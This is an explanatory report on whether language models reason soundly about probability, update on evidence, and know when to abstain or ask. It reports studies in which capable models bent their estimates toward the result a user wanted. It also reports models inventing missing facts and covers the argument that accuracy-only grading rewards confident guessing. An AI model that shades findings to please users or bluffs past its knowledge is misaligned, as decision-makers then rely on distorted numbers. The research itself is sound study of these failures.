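Token probabilities provided more information than the text. Mason and Anand's measure of how evenly the probability was spread over possible next tokens scored 75.7%. They then simulated a supervisor who could check only some of the answers and replaced any invented answers with a refusal. Without checks, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. Checking the longest 30% of answers raised this to 87.6%, and using token probabilities to choose which 30% to check raised it to 90.2%.

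Token probabilities failed on citations. The models assigned higher probabilities to invented references than to real ones, perhaps because an invented reference only has to look right. Checking whether each cited source existed, and using token probabilities for everything else, raised the figure to 91.8%. Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, but an analyst can look up a citation from any model.

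## Do models reason consistently about probabilities and update on evidence?

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the basic rules of probability far less often than people answering the same questions. Models have done less well at judging how much new evidence should change an estimate, and their conclusions can shift when a user says which answer they would like.

These weaknesses matter because many analytic judgements are never scored for accuracy. About 40% of the judgements that Mandel and Barnes collected in Canada were explanations of events or conditional forecasts, and nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met. If an analyst tells the minister there is a 70% chance that a certain commander ordered last night's shelling, the truth may never come out. The minister's staff can still check whether the analyst's probabilities are consistent with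 one another and whether they change sensibly when new evidence arrives.

### Two rules

The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%. Suppose an analyst gives the ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting six months and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of collapsing before then. At least one of these figures is wrong, and the analyst can improve the pair before knowing the outcome. Taking ten points off each gives 60% and 40%, which lowers the total squared error by 0.02 whether the ceasefire lasts (from 0.34 to 0.32) or collapses (from 0.74 to 0.72). This is why the same kind of correction helped the UK analysts with their four tribes.

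The conjunction rule is that two things together can't be more likely than either of them alone. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a description of a woman called Linda that fitted the stereotype of a feminist. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, and it can be hard to notice because extra detail can make a story more convincing even though it can't make it more likely. An analyst would commit the fallacy by giving a 30% chance that a ceasefire collapses and a 40% chance that it collapses because the monitors leave.

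### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had answered 78 questions shortly before the 2020 presidential election. The questions asked how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states, alone or in combination. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each person, telling it to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state.

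| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 100%, two candidates in one state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average distance from 100%, four possible results in two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |
| "A and B" rated above A or above B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A and B" rated above both A and B | about 22% | about 0.1% |
| "A or B" rated below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

So GPT-5 almost never broke the 100% rule, but it broke the conjunction rule nearly one time in five.

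The set-up may have helped GPT-5. It had access to its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so it could take its figure for Biden in Ohio and subtract it from 100. It no longer had those answers when it reached most of the combinations, which might be why it did worse on the conjunction rule. The researchers did not try other memory lengths. They also left GPT-5's default reasoning setting on, so it could work through each question even though the instructions asked for first impressions. But people also answered the single-state questions close together, and their paired answers still missed a total of 100% by 25 points on average.

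Recalling the answer to the Linda problem, which appears in a great many textbooks, can't directly explain GPT-5's low error rate, because questions about who will win Ohio and Missouri look nothing like that problem. Knowing who had won in 2020 doesn't explain it either. Imannezhad and colleagues repeated the test with 100 of the profiles and the 2028 election, naming only the parties, and the conjunction errors fell to 12.9%.

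GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule 18.8% of the time, so it does not apply the rule reliably. It may still have learned the rules of probability from textbooks and applied them to new questions, which would be a strength for an analyst's purposes.

### Gambling and card games

Consistent probabilities are of little use unless they lead to sensible decisions. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three standard psychological tasks to five models from 2024 and early 2025, and to 120 people per task. They recruited the people at two universities in Xi'an, China, and the average age was 19, so the study did not compare models with professionals.

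In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw 80 cards, choosing from any of four decks each time. Two decks pay more per card but carry occasional penalties so large that the other two are better in the long run. Players have to discover this as they play. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did, but the models received a list of their earlier choices and results in every round, while people presumably had to remember theirs.

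In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which one counts, and the rule changes without warning after eight consecutive correct matches. Four models did better than the human players, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as them. Those four models mostly erred by continuing to follow the old rule, while people's mistakes were mostly random. Even a perfect player will normally get a card wrong after the rule changes, so any player who makes few other mistakes will show the same pattern as the models. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that the models were reluctant to update.

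The Cambridge Gambling Task tests how people act on known odds. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, and the player can see how many are red and how many are blue. The player guesses the colour of the box holding the coin and stakes between 5% and 95% of their score. The models nearly always picked the more common colour, which people often failed to do when the split was six to four. But people adjusted their stakes to the odds more than the models did. They staked about a quarter of their score at six to four and much more when the odds were better. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the odds.

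Those two models also had the highest scores. Li and colleagues measured the players against a strategy that always stakes the maximum, because this gives the highest score on average. That strategy would be reckless for most real decisions. A win multiplies the score by 1.95 and a loss multiplies it by 0.05, so it takes five wins in a row to recover from one loss. A player who wants the fastest steady growth over many even bets should stake a share of 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning. This share is 20% when the split is six to four and 80% when it is nine to one. By this standard, people's rising stakes were more sensible than a constant 90%.

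### Revising a diagnosis

The feedback in these games was immediate and clear. An analyst is more likely to receive an ambiguous report and have to decide how much it should change an existing estimate. Bayes' theorem gives the answer in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a blood clot in the lung, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a finding is twice as common in patients with a clot as in patients without one, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds become 2 to 4, or a probability of 33%. A finding that is equally common in both groups should not change the doctor's estimate.

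Medical schools test this skill with script concordance tests. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then asks how much a new piece of information raises or lowers the likelihood of the diagnosis or the appropriateness of the treatment. The score reflects agreement with a panel of experts (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*). Answers usually earn credit according to how many experts chose them. If six of ten experts say "somewhat less likely", three say "no change" and one says "much less likely", these answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points.

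In a 2025 NEJM AI study, McCoy and colleagues used this kind of test to compare models with clinicians. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten sets. Nine of the sets were previously unreleased, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers. The human results came from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors training in a specialty) and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training).

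PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the published results for ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, while a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. Models matched or outperformed students on several of the exams, but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) gives a rough idea of the usual gaps between such groups. On that older test, which had different questions, students averaged 52%, residents 71% and specialists 77%.

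The models tended to update too far, choosing the most extreme answers too often and failing to recognise when new information should have changed nothing. Models trained to reason at length were especially prone to this, but o3 is one of them and ranked first, so the training can't be the whole explanation. The scoring may also make the problem look worse than it is. An answer that moves in the right direction but too far earns nothing if no expert chose it, and answers are scored against experts' opinions rather than the patient's true condition.

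Forecasting tests models' probabilistic reasoning without relying on expert opinion. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 ForecastBench questions. Encouraging the models to use Bayesian reasoning moved their forecasts from an average of 13 percentage points away from 50% to 20 points away, and worsened their Brier scores by 0.030. A model that applies Bayes' theorem with likelihood ratios that overstate the strength of each piece of evidence will end up too confident.

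Newer models may do better. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, reports scores from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4 on a different test of clinical reasoning. Most models were more accurate when they received laboratory results and imaging as well as text, so they made some use of the added evidence. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o1-preview outperformed physicians on some reasoning tasks. The same model scored only 58.2% on the script concordance questions. Diagnosing correctly may be a partly separate skill from judging how much one finding should change a diagnosis.

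### Keeping a conclusion under pressure

An estimate should change with the evidence, but not with what the decision-maker wants to hear. *Intelligence Without Integrity*, a working paper by Allen and Peterson (February 2026), tested whether 14 models could reach the right conclusion and whether they would keep it. The researchers invented price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger, so they knew the correct answer. The mergers eventually raised prices by 7 to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others, so the overall increase was about 4%.

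The models could run statistical code on the data. The researchers worded the request in three ways. The first prompt asked the model to determine the effect of mergers on prices, the second said the user wanted to show that hospitals raised prices after a merger, and the third said the user wanted to show that they did not. Most models answered each version 30 times. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops.

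They measured accuracy by how close a model came to the truth with the neutral prompt. To measure stability, they calculated how much of its neutral estimate a model gave up when the user hoped for no effect:

(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

A model that reports 4% when asked neutrally and 1% under pressure has given up 75% of its estimate.

The most accurate models were often the least stable. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects from the same data when the user wanted to find no effect. Allen and Peterson suggest that more capable models are better at inferring the desired result from the user's wording and have more defensible ways to analyse the data to produce it.

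One objection is that the prompts told the model to "use the attached dataset to show this effect", which it could reasonably treat as a request to argue one side. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant might change how it presents a result, but should not change the estimate. This is convincing if the user will rely on the number. The evidence that accuracy and stability trade off is weaker than the evidence that estimates shift, because it comes from only 14 models from four companies. Anyone who uses a model for analysis can run the same check by asking for the result neutrally, then asking again while hoping for one result, and again while hoping for the opposite.

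Allen and Peterson did not test people, and it is hard to find equally clean evidence about analysts under pressure from those they serve. The best-known case is the mistaken American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts denied changing any judgement because of political pressure, but it also thought that their working environment had discouraged doubts about the accepted view. Analysts may not notice this influence on themselves. Allen and Peterson point out that when an analyst is wrong, it is often impossible to tell an honest mistake from a motivated one.

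Human conclusions also vary when nobody is pushing for a particular answer. In a 2018 experiment that Allen and Peterson describe, 29 research teams analysed the same data and reported odds ratios from 0.89, a slight negative effect, to 2.93, a strong positive one. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread. Some kinds of pressure may improve judgement. The Canadian analysts may have benefited from having to answer to sceptical readers, who presumably wanted a sound argument more than a particular answer. Nobody yet knows whether models change their answers under pressure more easily than analysts do.

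### Models on a Delphi panel

Some important quantities can't be measured, so organisations ask a panel of experts to estimate them. A common procedure is the Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert makes an estimate alone and explains it. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates, sometimes over several rounds. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), three rounds typically take three to four months.

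Lorenz and Fritz ran the procedure with models in every role. A panel consisted of five copies of one model, each told to answer as a different specialist, such as a malware engineer or a threat analyst. A model also wrote the summary between rounds. The panels' estimates included how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level by 2300, which nobody can check today, so the researchers looked for tests that any reliable estimator should pass.

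The panels first answered similar questions with known answers. They had to predict how often an AI system would succeed at a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other systems. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results.

Hiding the names of the systems and the tasks lowered the correlation between estimates and true results from 0.97 to −0.22 on one set of tasks and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. The estimates therefore depended on relevant information. But most of the benefit came from the systems' names, which may have let the model draw on what it had learned about those systems in training.

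Comparisons with human experts were less conclusive. Two human panels estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malware with help from a language model. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by only 5.0 points on average, but the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. At least one human panel must therefore have been off by more than eight points on average, so agreement with either is weak evidence that the model's estimates were accurate. For sea level in 2050 under strong warming, the model panels' middle estimate was about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm.

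The written explanations helped to find errors. In a study of ransomware, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but most of the model panellists started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. They also reran the sea-level study with observations from after 2018, which a human panel would have had to meet again to do. The rerun lowered GPT-5.1's middle estimates by 11 to 28%.

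The panels were worse at estimating their own uncertainty. In the cybersecurity tests, the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time. Agreement within a panel was also a poor guide to uncertainty. In the ransomware study, different specialist roles played by the same model started 2.4 points apart and ended only 0.5 points apart after reading the summary. The same role played by different models started 4.8 points apart and ended 4.4 apart. Using several models therefore gives a better idea of the uncertainty than adding more roles. Lorenz and Fritz accept that none of their tests can conclusively prove an estimate right.

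### Coherent and wrong

If a set of probabilities is incoherent, at least one of them must be wrong, but a coherent set can still be inaccurate. An analyst who gives a ceasefire a 90% chance of lasting and a 10% chance of collapsing is as coherent as one who says 10% and 90%. If it lasts, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.81, where lower is better. GPT-5's probabilities for Georgia added up to almost exactly 100%, but they favoured Trump by about ten points on average, and Biden won the state. A slight lean towards the loser of a close race isn't necessarily a bad forecast.

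Correct updating has the same limitation, because Bayes' theorem doesn't supply the starting probability. Suppose two analysts are judging whether the commander ordered the shelling, and both receive evidence that he did, with a likelihood ratio of 10. One started at 1% and ends at about 9%, while the other started at 50% and ends at about 91%. They still disagree, although both updated correctly. To decide which of them to believe, the minister would need to know how well each has done on similar questions whose answers are now known.

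## Do models know when to abstain and when to ask?

Language models still answer many questions they should decline, and they usually guess instead of asking when a request is ambiguous. A suitable instruction makes them decline far more often. But small models tested with such an instruction declined at nearly the same rate whether the consequences of a mistake were minor or serious.

Suppose the minister asks whether an earlier ceasefire in the same war lasted six months. A forecaster who knows nothing about a particular case can still give a base rate, but the minister wants a fact for a speech. The model can answer, abstain or ask a clarifying question. The best choice depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

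### When an answer is worth giving

Say that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is a, an answer is worth on average

a − (1 − a) × L

This is positive only when a is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). Someone who chooses t first can set the penalty L to t/(1 − t).

With a threshold of 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Without the penalty for mistakes, the same answer has an expected score of 0.6, and even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining.

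The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. An official drafting a background note might accept a threshold of 0.5, while a minister about to speak in public might want 0.95, at which one wrong answer cancels out 19 right ones.

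The rule also requires a realistic estimate of the chance of being right. The models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by about nine percentage points on average. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that estimates its chance at 80% would answer, for an expected gain of 0.2 points. If its real chance is 71%, it would lose 0.16 points on average.

### How grading can reward guessing

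Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". Mistakes carry no penalty, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. They compare the models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so on this account they keep choosing the ones that guess.

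The paper explains separately where the errors come from. A model can learn spelling because the same patterns recur constantly, but an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that if a model is trained only to predict text, its error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appeared exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. The end date of a truce in a little-reported war may well be such a fact. Post-training could teach the model to decline these questions, and the grading argument is meant to explain why post-training often doesn't.

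The 2026 paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It compares two OpenAI models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%. They then looked at ten widely used tests and found only one that gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty.

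It is harder to show that this grading caused the guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper he co-wrote, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The later experiments show which models an accuracy score would favour, but not how developers made their choices. GPT-5-mini fits the argument poorly, because OpenAI released it even though declining so many questions lowered its accuracy. So even if grading pushes developers towards models that guess, they can resist that pressure.

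OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* argues that improving accuracy won't eliminate hallucinations. Accuracy will never reach 100%, it says, because some questions have no available answer, however large the model or good its search. It also argues that hallucinations are avoidable, since a model can abstain. Both points are correct, but a model that abstains on everything it might get wrong could end up answering very little.

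### Questions without an answer

A model faces a different problem when no amount of knowledge would help. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions and used them to test 20 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. They sorted the unanswerable questions into six kinds, which the minister's ceasefire can illustrate:

| Kind | Example |
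|---|---|
| Answer unknown | What did the two commanders agree in a call that nobody recorded? |
| False premise | Why did the monitors leave in March? (There were no monitors.) |
| Stale | Who commands the northern front? (It changed after the model's training.) |
| Subjective | Was the ceasefire fair to the rebels? |
| Underspecified context | Each crossing needs six monitors. How many is that in total? |
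| Underspecified intent | Did the ceasefire hold? (There were two.) |

Their broad definition of abstention covers "I don't know", an answer with a suitable caveat, a request for clarification, and a reply that points out a false premise. Another language model judged whether each response qualified. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

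The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Among Meta's Llama models, increasing the size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

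Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. That average covers only two models, each compared with the model it was built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek trained to reason, and the other was s1.1, which was built from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention also got worse on mathematics and science questions, where such training usually helps most. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of these questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence, so a word problem might ask how many apples were left without saying how many there were to begin with. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the problem anyway. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

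Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. On most kinds of question, the model got better at abstaining while it learned from example replies and from people's preferences. It then got worse during reinforcement learning, when it earned rewards for answers that software could check. Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading predicts this decline. But on questions with missing context, abstention fell most sharply earlier, while the model was learning from example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that those examples included too few questions of this kind. Rewards for guessing may therefore explain only part of the problem.

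Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained noticeably more when the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer gives a model before the user's first message, described the situations in which to abstain. Mistaken abstentions did not increase significantly. An intelligence service could add such instructions at no cost, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that they fix the underlying weakness.

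### Signs of unanswerability inside a model

Kirichenko and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, investigated this by giving five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters mathematics problems that had been made unsolvable, for instance by removing a key number or adding an impossible condition. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

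The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge. At other times they kept going back over the problem until they reached their 10,000-token limit, even after writing that information might be missing.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had detected the flaw by training simple classifiers on the models' activations, the internal numbers described in the section on confidence, using 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The classifiers became better at telling the two apart as the models' reasoning went on, and by the end most of them were right more than 80% of the time. The activations therefore contained information that the models' answers didn't reflect.

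That information may not amount to recognising that a problem has no solution. By the end of its reasoning, a model may already have written that something is missing, and the classifier could be detecting that text. Altered problems may also contain odd wording that gives them away. But Liu and colleagues have further evidence from interrupting the models during their reasoning and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had got stuck, it could say "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. The models could often explain the flaw too, but this is weaker evidence because they had been told that the problem was unanswerable.

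Liu and colleagues monitored the signal while the model worked and, when it indicated a flaw, prompted the model to consider abstaining. On one set of problems, this raised correct abstention from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest. Accuracy on answerable problems changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points in any of the five models. The method requires access to a model's activations, which the developer has but an analyst using an ordinary chatbot does not.

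### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, called an open rubric. They state in the question how the answer will be scored, for example that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. This sets the same confidence threshold for answering as a penalty of 3 points for a mistake. A model that follows the rule should guess freely in an exam and abstain when errors are serious.

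In February 2026, they tried this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1 point, each also scored better when told the rule. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models still abstained too rarely. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, which is the score for replying "I don't know" to every question.

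A model can also abstain too much. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told to answer four-option questions only if their confidence was above a stated level. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions in that experiment when the level was 10%. It should never have abstained at that level, because even a random choice between four options has a 25% chance of being right.

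The wording of the instruction also matters. When the stated confidence level was 100%, a model should always have abstained, since it can't be more than 100% confident. The researchers tried 20 versions of the instruction on Google's Gemma 3 27B, and with seven of them the model abstained no more than 80% of the time.

Moon, an independent researcher, separated the effect of the wording from that of the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), saved at different stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average to 91%.

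That increase is weak evidence of greater caution, because abstention did not rise with the threshold as it should have. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line in place and by 5.5 points without it. Some decisions made no sense under any fixed belief about the answer, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one. In the worst case, this happened on 40% of a model's questions.

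The models might have failed because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by giving them a proposed answer, the probability that it was correct, and the scoring rule. If the probability was 70%, for example, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so they hardly used the probability they were given.

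Moon's results come from a single-author preprint and from small models, and the four frontier models did respond to the threshold. Still, the results are a reason to vary the stated penalty for a mistake when testing a model and see whether its behaviour changes, because a high rate of abstention could just mean that the prompt mentioned abstaining.

Software can also decide for the model when to abstain. It estimates the chance that an answer is right, corrects that estimate using past results, and withholds the answer if the corrected estimate falls below a threshold. In Moon's tests, this method worked better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5 when the correction was fitted on the same set of questions. But when Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the method did worse than the line at a threshold of 0.75. Other forms of recalibration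 share this weakness.

Developers can also train the model to follow the rule. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) does this by stating in each training prompt how much abstaining is worth. Moon tried similar training on one small model, which didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen before. In other work that Moon cites, reinforcement learning sometimes produced a model that abstained every time.

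### The cost of declining too often

A model that never answers gives no wrong answers, but it is useless. To account for both wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions, researchers plot a model's accuracy on the questions it answers against the share of questions it answers. If the model's confidence is informative, accuracy is high when it answers only the questions it is surest of, and falls as it answers more. If its confidence is uninformative, accuracy stays flat, because declining questions removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion.

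GPT-5-mini's results give two points on such a curve. When it could abstain, it answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions and got 43% of those right. When it had to answer nearly everything, it got 22% right. If its original answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra ones were right, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a way of making the four larger models more selective. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Such a check would have caught an example in their 2025 paper, in which DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday despite being asked to reply only if it knew. These figures, which follow from the published scores and are approximate because of rounding, show what the check did when the models hadn't been told the scoring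 rule:

| Model | Share answered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% → 70% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 93% → 56% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 96% → 51% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% → 54% | 55% → 63% |

The check made every model more reliable, but it also discarded some right answers. Out of every 100 questions, Grok 4 lost about 13 right answers and avoided about 32 wrong ones. This raises its score if the penalty for a mistake is more than 0.41 points, but lowers it in an exam with no penalty for mistakes. For Gemini 3 Pro, the break-even penalty was about 0.53 points.

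The average score at any threshold follows directly from the two columns:

average score = share answered × (accuracy when answering − t) / (1 − t)

A model therefore gains from answering only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, Gemini 3 Pro with the check would score about 0.34 points per question and GPT-5 would roughly break even. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would still score higher by abstaining on every question. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more selective.

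Mistaken abstentions become a bigger problem when most questions are answerable, as an analyst's presumably are. Suppose 10 out of 100 questions have no answer, and a detector like Liu and colleagues' is right 80% of the time on both answerable and unanswerable questions. It would correctly flag 8 of the 10 unanswerable questions but also flag 18 of the 90 answerable ones, so more than two-thirds of its warnings would be false. Such a warning would be a better reason to check the question than to refuse it.

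### When to ask instead

Sometimes the missing information is easy to get. Suppose that asking the minister a question costs 0.2 points in time and patience, and that the reply settles the matter. The model can then give the right answer and earn 1, which leaves 0.8. With a mistake costing 3 points, the choices compare as follows:

| Chance of being right without asking | Answer | Abstain | Ask |
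|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0 | 0.8 |

Asking is the best choice until the model is 95% sure. Even if there is no penalty for mistakes, it is worth asking when the chance of being right is below 80%. So asking can be better than answering even when the model is sure enough that answering is better than abstaining.

If the model would otherwise abstain, a question with a 0.2 penalty is worth asking whenever there is more than a one-in-five chance that the reply will settle the matter. A question has no value if the reply can't change the answer. For example, if there were two earlier ceasefires, asking which one the minister means could change the answer from yes to no. Asking who signed it probably couldn't, unless the signatories help to identify the ceasefire. Asking well therefore requires noticing that information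 is missing and working out which information could change the answer.

In 2025, Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang published QuestBench, which tests whether models can choose the right question to ask. Each problem lacks one piece of information, and the model has to pick from a list the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics problems but chose correctly only about 40 to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They sometimes picked the wrong question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem. The task is easier than an analyst's work in one respect, because the model doesn't have to come up with the possible questions itself.

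Models are less likely to notice that they need to ask if an instruction seems clear enough to carry out. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models that can interpret images, using 6,069 pairs of a picture and an instruction for a robot. The models declined to act 41.3% of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when it could refer to more than one object, such as "pick up the cup" when there were three cups. Model size made little difference within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. The study also suggests that extra reasoning may lead a model to devise a workaround instead of recognising that no action is justified, which fits what Kirichenko and colleagues found with text.

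The ambiguous instructions are most like the minister's question about the ceasefire. Such a question looks normal, and the model can answer fluently about either ceasefire. A wrong guess has worse consequences when the model is an agent, which takes actions as well as writing text, because it may act on the guess before anyone can correct it.

A model that notices it is uncertain must also work out the cause. If the minister's meaning is unclear, the model should ask the minister. If a document is missing, it should search for it, and if nobody knows the answer, it should say so. *EARS* (2026), a paper on systems made up of several models, cites ConfuseBench, a test in which models struggled to identify the cause of their uncertainty. It also cites Abstain-R1, a training method that rewards a model both for declining an underspecified request and for following up with a clarification. Rewarding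 both makes sense, since a bare "I don't know" would leave the minister unaware that one more detail could produce an answer.

AbstentionBench can't show how well models ask questions, because it scores a useful question the same as a simple refusal. An intelligence service could run its own test by taking requests that its analysts have already clarified, removing the clarification and seeing what the model asks.

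### What analysts do about gaps

Analysts have more ways than chatbots to deal with missing information. They can write that a judgement rests on a single source, go back to the minister with questions, or ask collectors for an intercept or a satellite image. A chatbot can ask its user and perhaps search the web, but it normally can't send anyone to gather more information.

Collection can also take months, as the search for better evidence about the Abbottabad compound did, whereas answering a chatbot's question takes the user a few seconds. By the arithmetic above, a chatbot should ask for information much more readily than an analyst requests collection.

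Kalai and colleagues, Kirichenko and colleagues, and Moon compared models with one another or with a scoring rule, not with analysts answering the same questions. The nearest human parallel is Friedman's survey of military officers and officials, who could come closest to abstaining by answering 50%. Most respondents would have scored better by giving that answer every time, much as the four frontier models would have scored better by always abstaining at high thresholds. The questions and scoring differed too much to tell whether the models or the respondents did worse.

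The Canadian analysts could avoid committing by writing "might" or leaving a forecast out, but their scores don't show whether they did so when they should have. In a direct comparison, analysts and models would get the same incomplete files, be penalized for each question they asked, and be allowed to decline to answer.

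## Is there judgement behind the text, or only plausible wording?

Language models can reach the same verdicts as experts while relying on different cues, and they can tell only some of the time what they know. Some researchers argue that a model exercises no judgement at all, however good its answers are, but parts of that argument go beyond the evidence. Researchers have found signals inside models that distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, and changing those signals can change whether the model answers.

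Forecasting scores can't settle the dispute. They measure a model's outputs, and the sceptics' claim is about the process that produces them.

### Seven differences

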